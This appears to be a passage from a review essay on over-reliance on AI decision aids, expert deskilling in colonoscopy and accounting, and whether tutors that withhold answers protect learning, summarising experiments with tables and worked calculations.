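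Buçinca and colleagues studied over-reliance in their meal experiment. They recruited 260 US adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 199 for the analysis. They excluded 49 of the others for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Participants didn't need to be experts in nutrition. The simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second-most carbohydrate.

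| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

(The middle column combines two designs, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure.)

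Forcing people to wait, click or answer first clearly reduced their over-reliance on the AI when choosing which ingredient to remove, but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI were right almost twice as often as those with a forcing design. Overall accuracy was practically the same with and without forcing, so people with a forcing design must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right.

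We can estimate how much. If *R* is accuracy when the AI is right, then for the first choice:

with an explanation, 0.75*R* + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, so *R* is about 72%;

with forcing, 0.75*R* + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.57, so *R* is about 67%.

Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. At those rates, the two designs are equally good when the AI is right 79% of the time, and the plain explanation works better with a more accurate AI. The 79% figure is rough because it depends on a small difference between rounded averages. The same calculation for both choices together gives a break-even point of about 56%. Either way, the case for forcing gets weaker as the AI improves, unless the AI's rare mistakes are unusually serious.

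People wanted to use the forcing designs only slightly less than plain explanations, though the experiment is often cited as evidence that people dislike forcing designs. On a five-point scale, their wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with plain explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but not more mentally demanding. Having no AI was the least popular option, at 3.13.

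More worryingly, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chooses between two aids by asking staff which one they like could easily choose the one that misleads them more.

### Which questions helped with an AI's plan

The content of a question matters too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 214 people used AI for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another group considered how the result would change if the AI altered an important step. A third group did both, and a fourth went straight to the draft.

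Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported, but people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Asking both sets was no better than asking one, and the researchers warn that it may be harmful. Adding more questions to a reflection machine may therefore not improve it.

Questions about assumptions may have worked better because they sent people back to the request. If someone asks for a summary of complaints and the AI plans to summarise all the reviews, asking what the plan assumes could expose the mistake. Asking what would happen if the AI sorted the reviews by date is more interesting but probably wouldn't expose it. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation. It also didn't test what happens when people have no answer to check, because all four groups saw the AI's draft.

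### Investors who had to write down their plan

Most of these tasks have a right answer that takes a minute or two to find, but the one in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* does not. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to build an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old with about ten years to invest, choosing from 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which holds a collection of shares.

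Each participant built a first portfolio alone and then revised it twice, once with each of two assistants, in random order. When participants clicked a button, RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked participants to write down their plans and reasons, then inserted comments into that text. For example, it pointed out that two biotechnology funds had different focuses and might be worth combining. The researchers told it to avoid recommending particular funds. Both assistants used the same language model and the same data about the funds.

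The participants were mostly experienced private investors, not professional advisers. The researchers first used an online recruitment service to look for people who had invested in these funds, but four of the first five recruits couldn't adequately answer basic questions about their own experience. The team then turned to its own contacts. Other online experiments that take participants' word for their expertise may have the same problem.

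| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Found that it gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Would use it in real life | 86% | 76% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

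ExtendAI took twice as long as RecommendAI, and people spent almost all of the extra time before they got any feedback. Writing their plan took them an average of 8.4 minutes. After the feedback arrived, they began trading in less than two minutes, about as quickly as with RecommendAI. Writing the plan may therefore have produced most of the benefit, and the AI's comments little of it. A third group that wrote a plan but received no comments would have helped to settle this.

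The evidence is weak for Reicherts and colleagues' conclusion that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions. Portfolios became more evenly spread across countries with ExtendAI, but slightly more evenly spread across industries with RecommendAI. The number of countries added varied so widely from person to person that a difference of 0.7 means very little. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and did not test any of the differences for statistical significance.

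The gap between confidence and satisfaction is more striking. With RecommendAI, 18 of the 21 people felt confident before they saw how their portfolio had performed, and 9 felt satisfied afterwards. With ExtendAI, 14 felt confident and 14 felt satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the recommendations, or that they didn't feel the decisions were their own and blamed the AI for poor results. But the researchers had invented the prices, and a sensible portfolio can easily lose money over two years, so satisfaction with the result is a poor measure of whether someone chose well.

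The interviews help explain the even split in preference. Some people liked that RecommendAI gave them something definite to act on. Others felt that it had taken over, and one said he had followed it without thinking much. ExtendAI gave people more control, but some found its comments too vague to use. One participant, however, found RecommendAI more work because he wanted to check every recommendation.

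The timing of ExtendAI's comments also mattered. People who had not quite made up their minds tended to find them useful, while those who had already worked out a detailed plan often defended it. One of them said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy." Asking people to answer first keeps the AI from influencing their initial thinking, but it also gives them a position to defend. Designers might do better to ask for a rough first view than a finished argument.

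Reicherts and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Ma and others, which used a simple text-classification task. It compared giving users recommendations, giving them balanced evidence for each answer, and raising objections to their own choice. Each had advantages and disadvantages, and recommendations weren't always the most effective.

### X-rays with evidence on both sides

In *Let Me Think!* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tested showing readers evidence for and against an AI's advice in orthopaedic radiology. The reader saw the AI's advice about an X-ray, along with two similar earlier cases in which the AI had given the same advice, correctly in one and wrongly in the other. Maps on the images showed which areas had influenced the AI. The reader could then consider which earlier case the new one resembled more.

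This did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. More experienced users still valued it highly, whereas the spine clinicians who tried the reflection machine thought its questions would mainly help novices. Experienced readers may get more out of comparing images than answering questions about a patient's record. However, the meal experiment showed that liking an aid is not evidence that it works.

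The display may explain some of the disappointing result. It always shows one success and one failure, however reliable the AI is. Suppose the AI has reported a fracture in 100 similar patients and been right about 90 of them. The reader sees one of the 90 and one of the 10, so the evidence looks evenly balanced, as it would if the AI had been right about only 50. A reader who trusted that impression would doubt good advice too much. Adding the AI's overall record would correct the impression, but it would also make the display more like a plain recommendation.

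The study did not test Miller's evaluative AI either, because the AI's advice was on the screen from the start and the evidence was about whether to trust that advice. This is still reasoning backward from a recommendation, so a weak result is only slight evidence against aids that present evidence and withhold the answer.

### Few trials with working professionals

Some of the best evidence for withholding recommendations from professionals comes from an experiment with pilots by Zhang and others, summarised by Reicherts and colleagues. One kind of aid recommended an airport, while another supported pilots throughout the decision by collecting relevant information and highlighting constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted the second aid more readily and over-relied on it less. Combining it with recommendations led to faster decisions.

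This kind of aid saves pilots the work of gathering information from several sources, which was their main difficulty, and leaves the interpretation to them without asking questions. That may suit experts better than questions do, since they often have little time and already have plenty to consider. It would be useful to know whether a similar aid could help auditors, who also have to combine scattered evidence.

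Larger trials with doctors, such as those by Spitzer et al. and Everett et al., have mostly compared one kind of recommendation with another. Neither trial had a group that received only questions. Direct comparisons of questions and recommendations among practising professionals are still rare, and the few studies that come close are small or mix questions with advice.

Part of the reason is the number of experts needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracy rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

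*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

readings. For rates of 80% and 85%, that is about 900 readings per group, or 45 doctors reading 20 cases each. The true number would be higher, because readings by the same doctor tend to resemble one another. Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 readings in total, or about 500 for each of their four groups. A trial of that size could reliably detect a difference of about seven points, but a difference of three or four could easily escape it.

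Experiments with the public can't fill this gap, because expertise could change the result in either direction. Expert chess players benefited much more from a flag than novices did, which suggests that studies of lay people may understate how much question-style aids can help specialists. But a specialist may already have thought of everything the questions cover, in which case they only take up time.

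There is also very little evidence about what happens once the aid is gone. The chess experiment followed players only for the rest of a game, which is too short to show whether they had gained or lost skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) did examine skill, using a design that gives people the AI's answer and explains how its reasoning differs from the response a person would probably give. This improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing their accuracy. An aid may therefore be able to teach people without withholding its answer.

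The table below sets the main comparisons side by side. A dash means that there is no result to compare.

| Comparison | Task | Subjects | Immediate accuracy | Later performance | Time | User preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eining et al. | Judging fraud risk | Auditors | Dialogue system best, then the score; both beat the checklist and no aid | – | – | – |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Chess | About 300 players, 36 with master titles | Best move helped most; a flag also helped | Worse after a shown move, better after a flag | Quick when shown a move, slower afterwards | – |
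| Danry and colleagues | Spotting flawed arguments | 204 people; no expertise required | Questions beat explanations and no feedback on flawed statements | – | – | – |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Replacing ingredients in meals | 199 lay people | Forcing and explanations equal overall; forcing better when the AI was wrong | – | One forcing design added 30 seconds | No significant difference, but forcing seemed more complex |
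| Ghosh and colleagues | Reviewing an AI's plan and draft | 214 people doing writing tasks | Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most | – | – | "What if" questions seemed more helpful |
| Reicherts and colleagues | Building a portfolio | 21 people, mostly experienced private investors | No single right answer; differences in diversification small and mixed | – | Twice as long with ExtendAI | 11 preferred recommendations, 10 preferred comments on their plan |
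| Cabitza and colleagues | Reading orthopaedic X-rays | Clinical readers with varying experience | No significant gain from evidence for and against | – | – | More experienced users valued it highly |
| Zhang and others | Choosing an airport | Pilots | Less over-reliance with continuous support | – | Faster when combined with recommendations | Pilots accepted continuous support better |

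## Whether experts lose unaided skill

Chess players who had just seen the best move played worse on the moves that followed, but they had not lost their skill at chess. Deskilling would be slower and more serious, and would show up when doctors or auditors who have worked with an aid for months or years have to manage without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy studies, which conflict. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a clear drop in unaided performance at four Polish centres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant change at three Norwegian clinics.

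### How a skill could fade

Lack of practice is the obvious cause of lost skill. An accountant whose software calculates all depreciation stops doing the calculations and may not remember the rules after a few years. Feedback also becomes less useful. When a radiologist who accepted the software's result later hears of a missed cancer, they learn mostly about the software, and less about their own search than if they had searched the scan alone.

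An aid can also change how people search visually. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, and AI systems now draw boxes around possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall). In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when such a system was running. They may have been waiting for boxes instead of searching. A doctor who kept that habit with the system off would miss polyps even if their knowledge of polyps hadn't declined.

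Doctors probably take years to lose knowledge, but they could start searching less carefully within days of getting an AI system and recover just as quickly once they know it is no longer there. Both count as deskilling, but only lost knowledge would require retraining.

### What a study has to measure

To show deskilling, researchers have to measure the same people, working without the aid, before and after a period of using it. They also need a comparison group that never gets the aid, because performance can change for other reasons, such as a new camera or a different mix of patients. If *A* is the unaided performance of the people who used the aid and *C* that of the comparison group, then

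effect of exposure = (*A*after − *A*before) − (*C*after − *C*before).

Suppose detection falls from 30% to 25% among doctors who used AI and from 30% to 28% among those who didn't. The effect of AI use is a loss of 3 percentage points, although a before-and-after comparison of only the doctors who used AI would give 5.

Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study had such a group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which sets out a method for testing people once assistance ends, argues that the Polish study's before-and-after comparison raises a concern about deskilling but can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

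### Two colonoscopy studies

The Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare procedures from the three months before AI arrived with procedures on AI-off days in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) or a cancer.

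In Norway, 13 endoscopists each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were fairly inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues had expected AI to improve detection and the improvement to last after they removed the AI.

| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endoscopists** | 19 | 6 | 7 |
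| **Unaided procedures, before and after** | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| **What counted as a detection** | Adenoma of any size, or cancer | Polyp of 5 mm or more | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
| **Detection before AI** | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| **Detection with AI** | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| **Unaided detection after exposure** | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| **Odds ratio, unaided after against before** | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

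(An odds ratio below 1 means that detection became less likely. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.)

AI clearly helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, but not afterwards. Their unaided detection rate seems to have risen by more than four points, but mostly because three of the seven, who had some of the lowest rates to begin with, did 299 of the 678 procedures in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, shows almost no change.

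### Why the results might differ

The age difference between the Polish patients in the two periods can't explain much of the fall in adenoma detection. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. With that 21-point gap, the share of older patients would have to drop by 6/21, or about 29 percentage points, to lower detection by 6 points. The later group also included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex left the result practically unchanged.

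Differences that the records don't capture are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. Doctors may also have hurried, but there are no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

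The results from days when the AI was on make lost skill alone a less convincing explanation. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the Polish doctors had lost unaided skill while AI made up for it, they should have done at least as well on those days as before AI arrived. They found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before it arrived, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors were less attentive even with the AI on, or the AI helped less than usual, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

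Five women among the 19 endoscopists also accounted for about two-thirds of the total drop, as their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest. Doctors with more skill may have more to lose, but unusually high figures also tend to fall when measured again. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean could explain the large falls at those two centres.

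The choice of outcome may matter too, because inattentive doctors would probably miss small polyps first, and the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats the objection that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but advanced adenomas were too rare for this result to rule one out. If doctors had found a fifth fewer, the average would have dropped from 0.062 per procedure to about 0.050. That is a difference of 0.012, and the confidence interval allowed for a difference of up to 0.03 in either direction.

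Chance could account for some of the disagreement. The interval for experienced Norwegians excludes an odds ratio as low as the 0.69 found in Poland, but its lower end, 0.76, would still mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two intervals also overlap, and a true odds ratio of 0.8, or a loss of about four percentage points, would be compatible with both studies.

The Norwegian study was also too small. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 procedures per phase would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the usual formula for comparing two rates gives about 1,370. With just over 1,000 procedures per phase, they could reliably detect a change of about 5.5 points among experienced doctors, but could easily have missed smaller losses.

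The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, and people at that stage usually improve with practice. Their unchanged rate might therefore reflect ordinary learning offsetting some harm from AI. This is much less likely for the experienced group.

### Withdrawn or merely absent

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Doctors who are without AI for only a day may not readjust to working unaided. If so, the lapse seen in the Polish study was temporary and would disappear once AI was removed permanently. Similarly, a mammography experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that readers detected less when they expected AI support.

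A third study partly tests this idea. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it, much as in Poland. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had been good at finding adenomas from the start. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies.

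The Japanese doctors' improvement over three years counts against the idea that working with AI on some days is enough to make people worse on the others. It doesn't rule out a short dip, because a three-year trend could easily hide a drop in the first three months, the only period the Polish study covered. The Japanese doctors may also have improved for other reasons.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed despite the researchers' matching.

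The drop in Poland is large enough to take seriously, but the case that AI caused it is weak, and the case that it reflects lost knowledge is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the drop to doctors becoming less motivated and focused without AI, which is closer to complacency than to lost knowledge.

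A better trial would randomly give AI to some doctors and not to others, then measure both groups with the AI switched off. If unaided detection stayed at 28.4% in the comparison group and fell to 22.4% in the AI group, the trial would need about 1,700 unaided procedures in each group before exposure and another 1,700 in each after. That is 6,800 in total, compared with 1,443 in the Polish study. In radiology, researchers could do this much more cheaply by asking people to read the same kind of archived scans each year, since the correct answers are already known.

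### The accountants who lost their software

The clearest account of professionals finding that they could no longer do a task comes from accounting, though the software involved wasn't modern AI. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European firm that kept other companies' books. Part of its work was tracking how clients' buildings, machines and other assets lost value, which is complicated because accounting and tax rules differ and the differences build up over the years.

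In 2008 the firm bought a program that did the calculations and produced reports ready for the tax office. In 2015 managers removed it to simplify the firm's computer systems. The replacement had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling with the task, and the firm had to put staff through a laborious process of relearning it.

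The interviews show how this happened. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one accountant said. The accountants first stopped following the calculations, although the program could display its reasoning. They then lost interest in tax rules because the program's makers updated it whenever the law changed, and one recalled tuning out during internal training. Finally, they stopped checking the reports. When the tax office asked questions, another accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested.

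Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Relying on the program made people complacent, so they practiced less and found the manual task harder, which gave them another reason to rely on the program. Nobody noticed this while the program was working. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge current, but that person was unhappy with the decision to remove the program and left soon afterward.

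The case has serious gaps as a measurement of deskilling. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people but never tested anyone's ability. Two of the accountants had joined the department around when the program arrived and never learned the finer points of the task, so theirs is partly a case of never-skilling. The rules had also changed, so even someone who remembered everything from 2008 would have needed retraining in 2015.

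Even so, the firm had to teach people a task that was part of their job, which shows more about their skill than a change in a detection rate can. This doesn't settle whether using the software was a mistake. In Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and blames the trouble on complacency.

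### The theory of technology dominance

Arnold and Sutton predicted this kind of loss in 1998. They were trying to explain why professional firms had largely abandoned the expert systems they had recently promoted, and how such systems might affect their users. In their theory of technology dominance, experienced professionals rely on a system when the task is complex, the system is familiar and its reasoning fits their own. They expected that the longer auditors used such a system, the more their own ability in that area would decline. Eventually the whole profession's knowledge would grow more slowly, because fewer people would work through the problems that advance it.

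In *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) describe in more detail how experts might lose skill. Experts who trust a system take what they call "skill-layoffs", periods in which they leave part of the work to it. If these last long enough, the expert becomes more like a novice, and so easier for the system to mislead. The risk should be greater when users can't see how the system reaches its conclusions. Making the reasoning visible may not be enough, though, because the accountants using the accounting program could see its reasoning and rarely looked.

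Some evidence from audit fits the theory. *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012) found qualitative evidence linking auditors' dependence on decision aids to lower knowledge. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) cite research in which restrictive audit systems appeared to hold back early-career accountants' learning. But the link Axelsen found could also arise because auditors who know less depend more on the aids.

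The Norwegian result doesn't refute the theory either. The theory's predictions apply only to people who rely on the system, and AI did not raise detection among the experienced Norwegians even while it was on. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing, and the experienced ones may have largely ignored it. The theory is difficult to test unless researchers measure reliance separately, because a lack of reliance could explain any finding of no skill loss.

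### Measurements and worries in other fields

In other professions, there is far more concern about skill loss than data on it. Of the nine main studies in Sánchez's October 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided performance after a period of using AI. The review did not include the Norwegian or Japanese results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists published the same month, reports no direct evidence of deskilling in their field. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* still identifies trainees' unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

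Surveys of experts' concerns can't show whether they have lost unaided skill. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists in several countries about the risk. These answers may help a hospital plan its training, but people can worry about a skill they still have or lose one without worrying. One of the accountants, asked whether she had been concerned about relying on the program, told the researchers she had "no worries whatsoever."

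### Skills that may safely lapse

Not every lost skill is worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after typing arrived and changing gears after automatic cars arrived. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend on something more useful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation" and argue that it isn't inherently harmful. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter.

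The numbers can support them. Suppose AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on, and using it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. If *s* is the share of procedures with AI, patients gain overall when

8*s* > 6(1 − *s*), or *s* > 6/14.

A hospital would therefore have to use AI in more than about 43% of procedures. One that used it in almost all of them would find many more adenomas despite a considerable loss of unaided skill.

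That calculation assumes the 8-point gain stays the same as the doctor's skill declines. It may if the AI mostly finds polyps that doctors would have missed, and the doctor only has to look where the box appears. But if the doctor also has to notice what the AI misses, the gain will shrink along with the skill. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that losing expertise becomes a problem when workers are still accountable for a task they no longer understand well enough to take over.

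Experts can also lose an aid that still works. Managers removed the accounting program while it was working perfectly, not realising how much the accountants depended on it. Much the same could happen if a supplier went out of business or a hospital changed its equipment.

Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. They compare AI to calculators and autopilot. Autopilot is an awkward example for their side because, as the Polish researchers point out in their reply, aviation studies have found that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

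When clinicians practice without AI on real patients, those patients lose whatever help the AI would have given. Simulated cases avoid this, though people may search more carefully when they know it is a test. Practice would have been much simpler for the accountants, who could each have worked out one client's depreciation by hand every year and compared it with the program's answer. The firm would then have discovered the problem well before 2015.

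## Whether withholding the answer protects learning

The two accountants who joined their department around the time its depreciation program arrived could not have lost the skill, because they had never had it. Never-skilling can look like progress. Suppose a trainee radiologist spends a year reading mammograms that software has already graded. Without the software, she gets 40% of grades right at the start of the year and 55% at the end. Another trainee, who spends the year working without the software, goes from 40% to 75%. A before-and-after test of the first trainee would show a gain of 15 points, even though training with the software left her 20 points behind the second.

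An aid that asks questions should reduce that loss, because the trainee still has to produce the grade herself. Experiments with pupils, programmers and online workers give this idea some support, but their evidence that withholding answers prevents harm is stronger than their evidence that it builds skill.

### Attempting an answer and reading one

Psychologists have found that people usually remember material better after trying to recall it than after rereading it, a result called the testing effect. A trainee who grades a scan before seeing the answer has to search her memory for similar cases, and she finds out which features she can't interpret. When she learns the right grade, she can connect it to any mistake she made. If the grade is on the screen from the start, every feature can seem to fit it, and she may think she could have worked it out herself.

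*EduGuard* (2026) applies this to programming. Its tutor asks students to trace a loop or predict a program's output instead of showing them corrected code, and a small pilot with undergraduates found better learning and less over-reliance. But a tutor meant to be Socratic leaked solutions about as often as an ordinary one (25% versus 23% on the paper's measure). *SafeTutors* (2026) also warns that tutors may give in when students press for the answer, and cites older research linking poor learning to "hint abuse", in which students use up the hints to avoid doing the work.

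Attempting an answer also does little for someone who has no idea how to begin. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari gave some of their 274 participants ChatGPT-written worked solutions to maths problems. Those participants improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for people who had no help. A tutor that kept questioning a stuck student could easily do worse than the worked solutions did. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier study of whether guided tutors change their help when a student stays stuck.

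### Pupils with an open chatbot or a guided tutor

Bastani and colleagues (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both kinds of help on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised it, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups. One group practised with only textbooks and notes, one could also use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and one could use a guided tutor instructed to give hints and not the answer.

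An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average scores without AI and the estimated effect of each tool, which together imply:

| | No AI | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Practice, relative to no AI | – | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Unaided exam score | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Exam, relative to no AI | – | 17% lower | 1% lower (not significant) |

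The 17% drop is relative to a low score, so it amounts to about 5 points out of 100. Pupils with the guided tutor did more than twice as well during practice as those with textbooks, but no better in the exam. The margin of error for that exam comparison runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The hints prevented the harm done by the open chatbot but added no measurable skill.

The pupils didn't notice any of this. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

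The trial doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the two tools also differed in accuracy. The researchers gave the guided tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The open chatbot had neither, and it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked for it. Its users may have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

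Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems on which the chatbot made many mistakes with problems on which it made few. Its mistakes badly hurt pupils' practice scores but had much less effect on the matching exam problems. On average, 42% of its answers contained an error of logic and 8% an error of arithmetic. Putting those rates into the researchers' statistical model splits the harm in the exam roughly as follows:

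3.5 points + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9) = 5.5 points.

About 3.5 points of harm would therefore remain even if the chatbot were always right, though this estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be zero. The estimate supports the researchers' view that pupils mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch", as does the pupils' most common message to it, "What is the answer?"

A guided tutor can sometimes improve learning as well as prevent harm. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a randomised trial by Kestin and others found that physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a specially designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes. The Hechinger Report explains that this tutor had the correct solutions, kept its messages to a few sentences and gave away only one step at a time. Because the trial compared the tutor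 with a class, it can't show whether students would have learned less if the same tutor had given full answers.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Professionals become beginners again when they have to learn a new tool. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, with written instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

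The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, Lenharo reports. The AI users were not significantly faster either, as some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people most need when they review a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (typically three, compared with one for AI users) and had to fix them alone.

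The researchers then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
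| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged about 33% and the last three about 69%. The latter is almost the same as the 67% for people without AI, so even the better ways of using AI seem to have preserved learning without improving it. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how to use AI, and those who already understood this kind of programming may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

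The two people who got the complete code first and asked about it afterwards scored highest. Two people are too few to prove much, but their scores are a reason to doubt that seeing the answer harms learning by itself. What people do after seeing it may matter more. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough, and aids that only make the user wait may not help.

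### Learning from suggested answers

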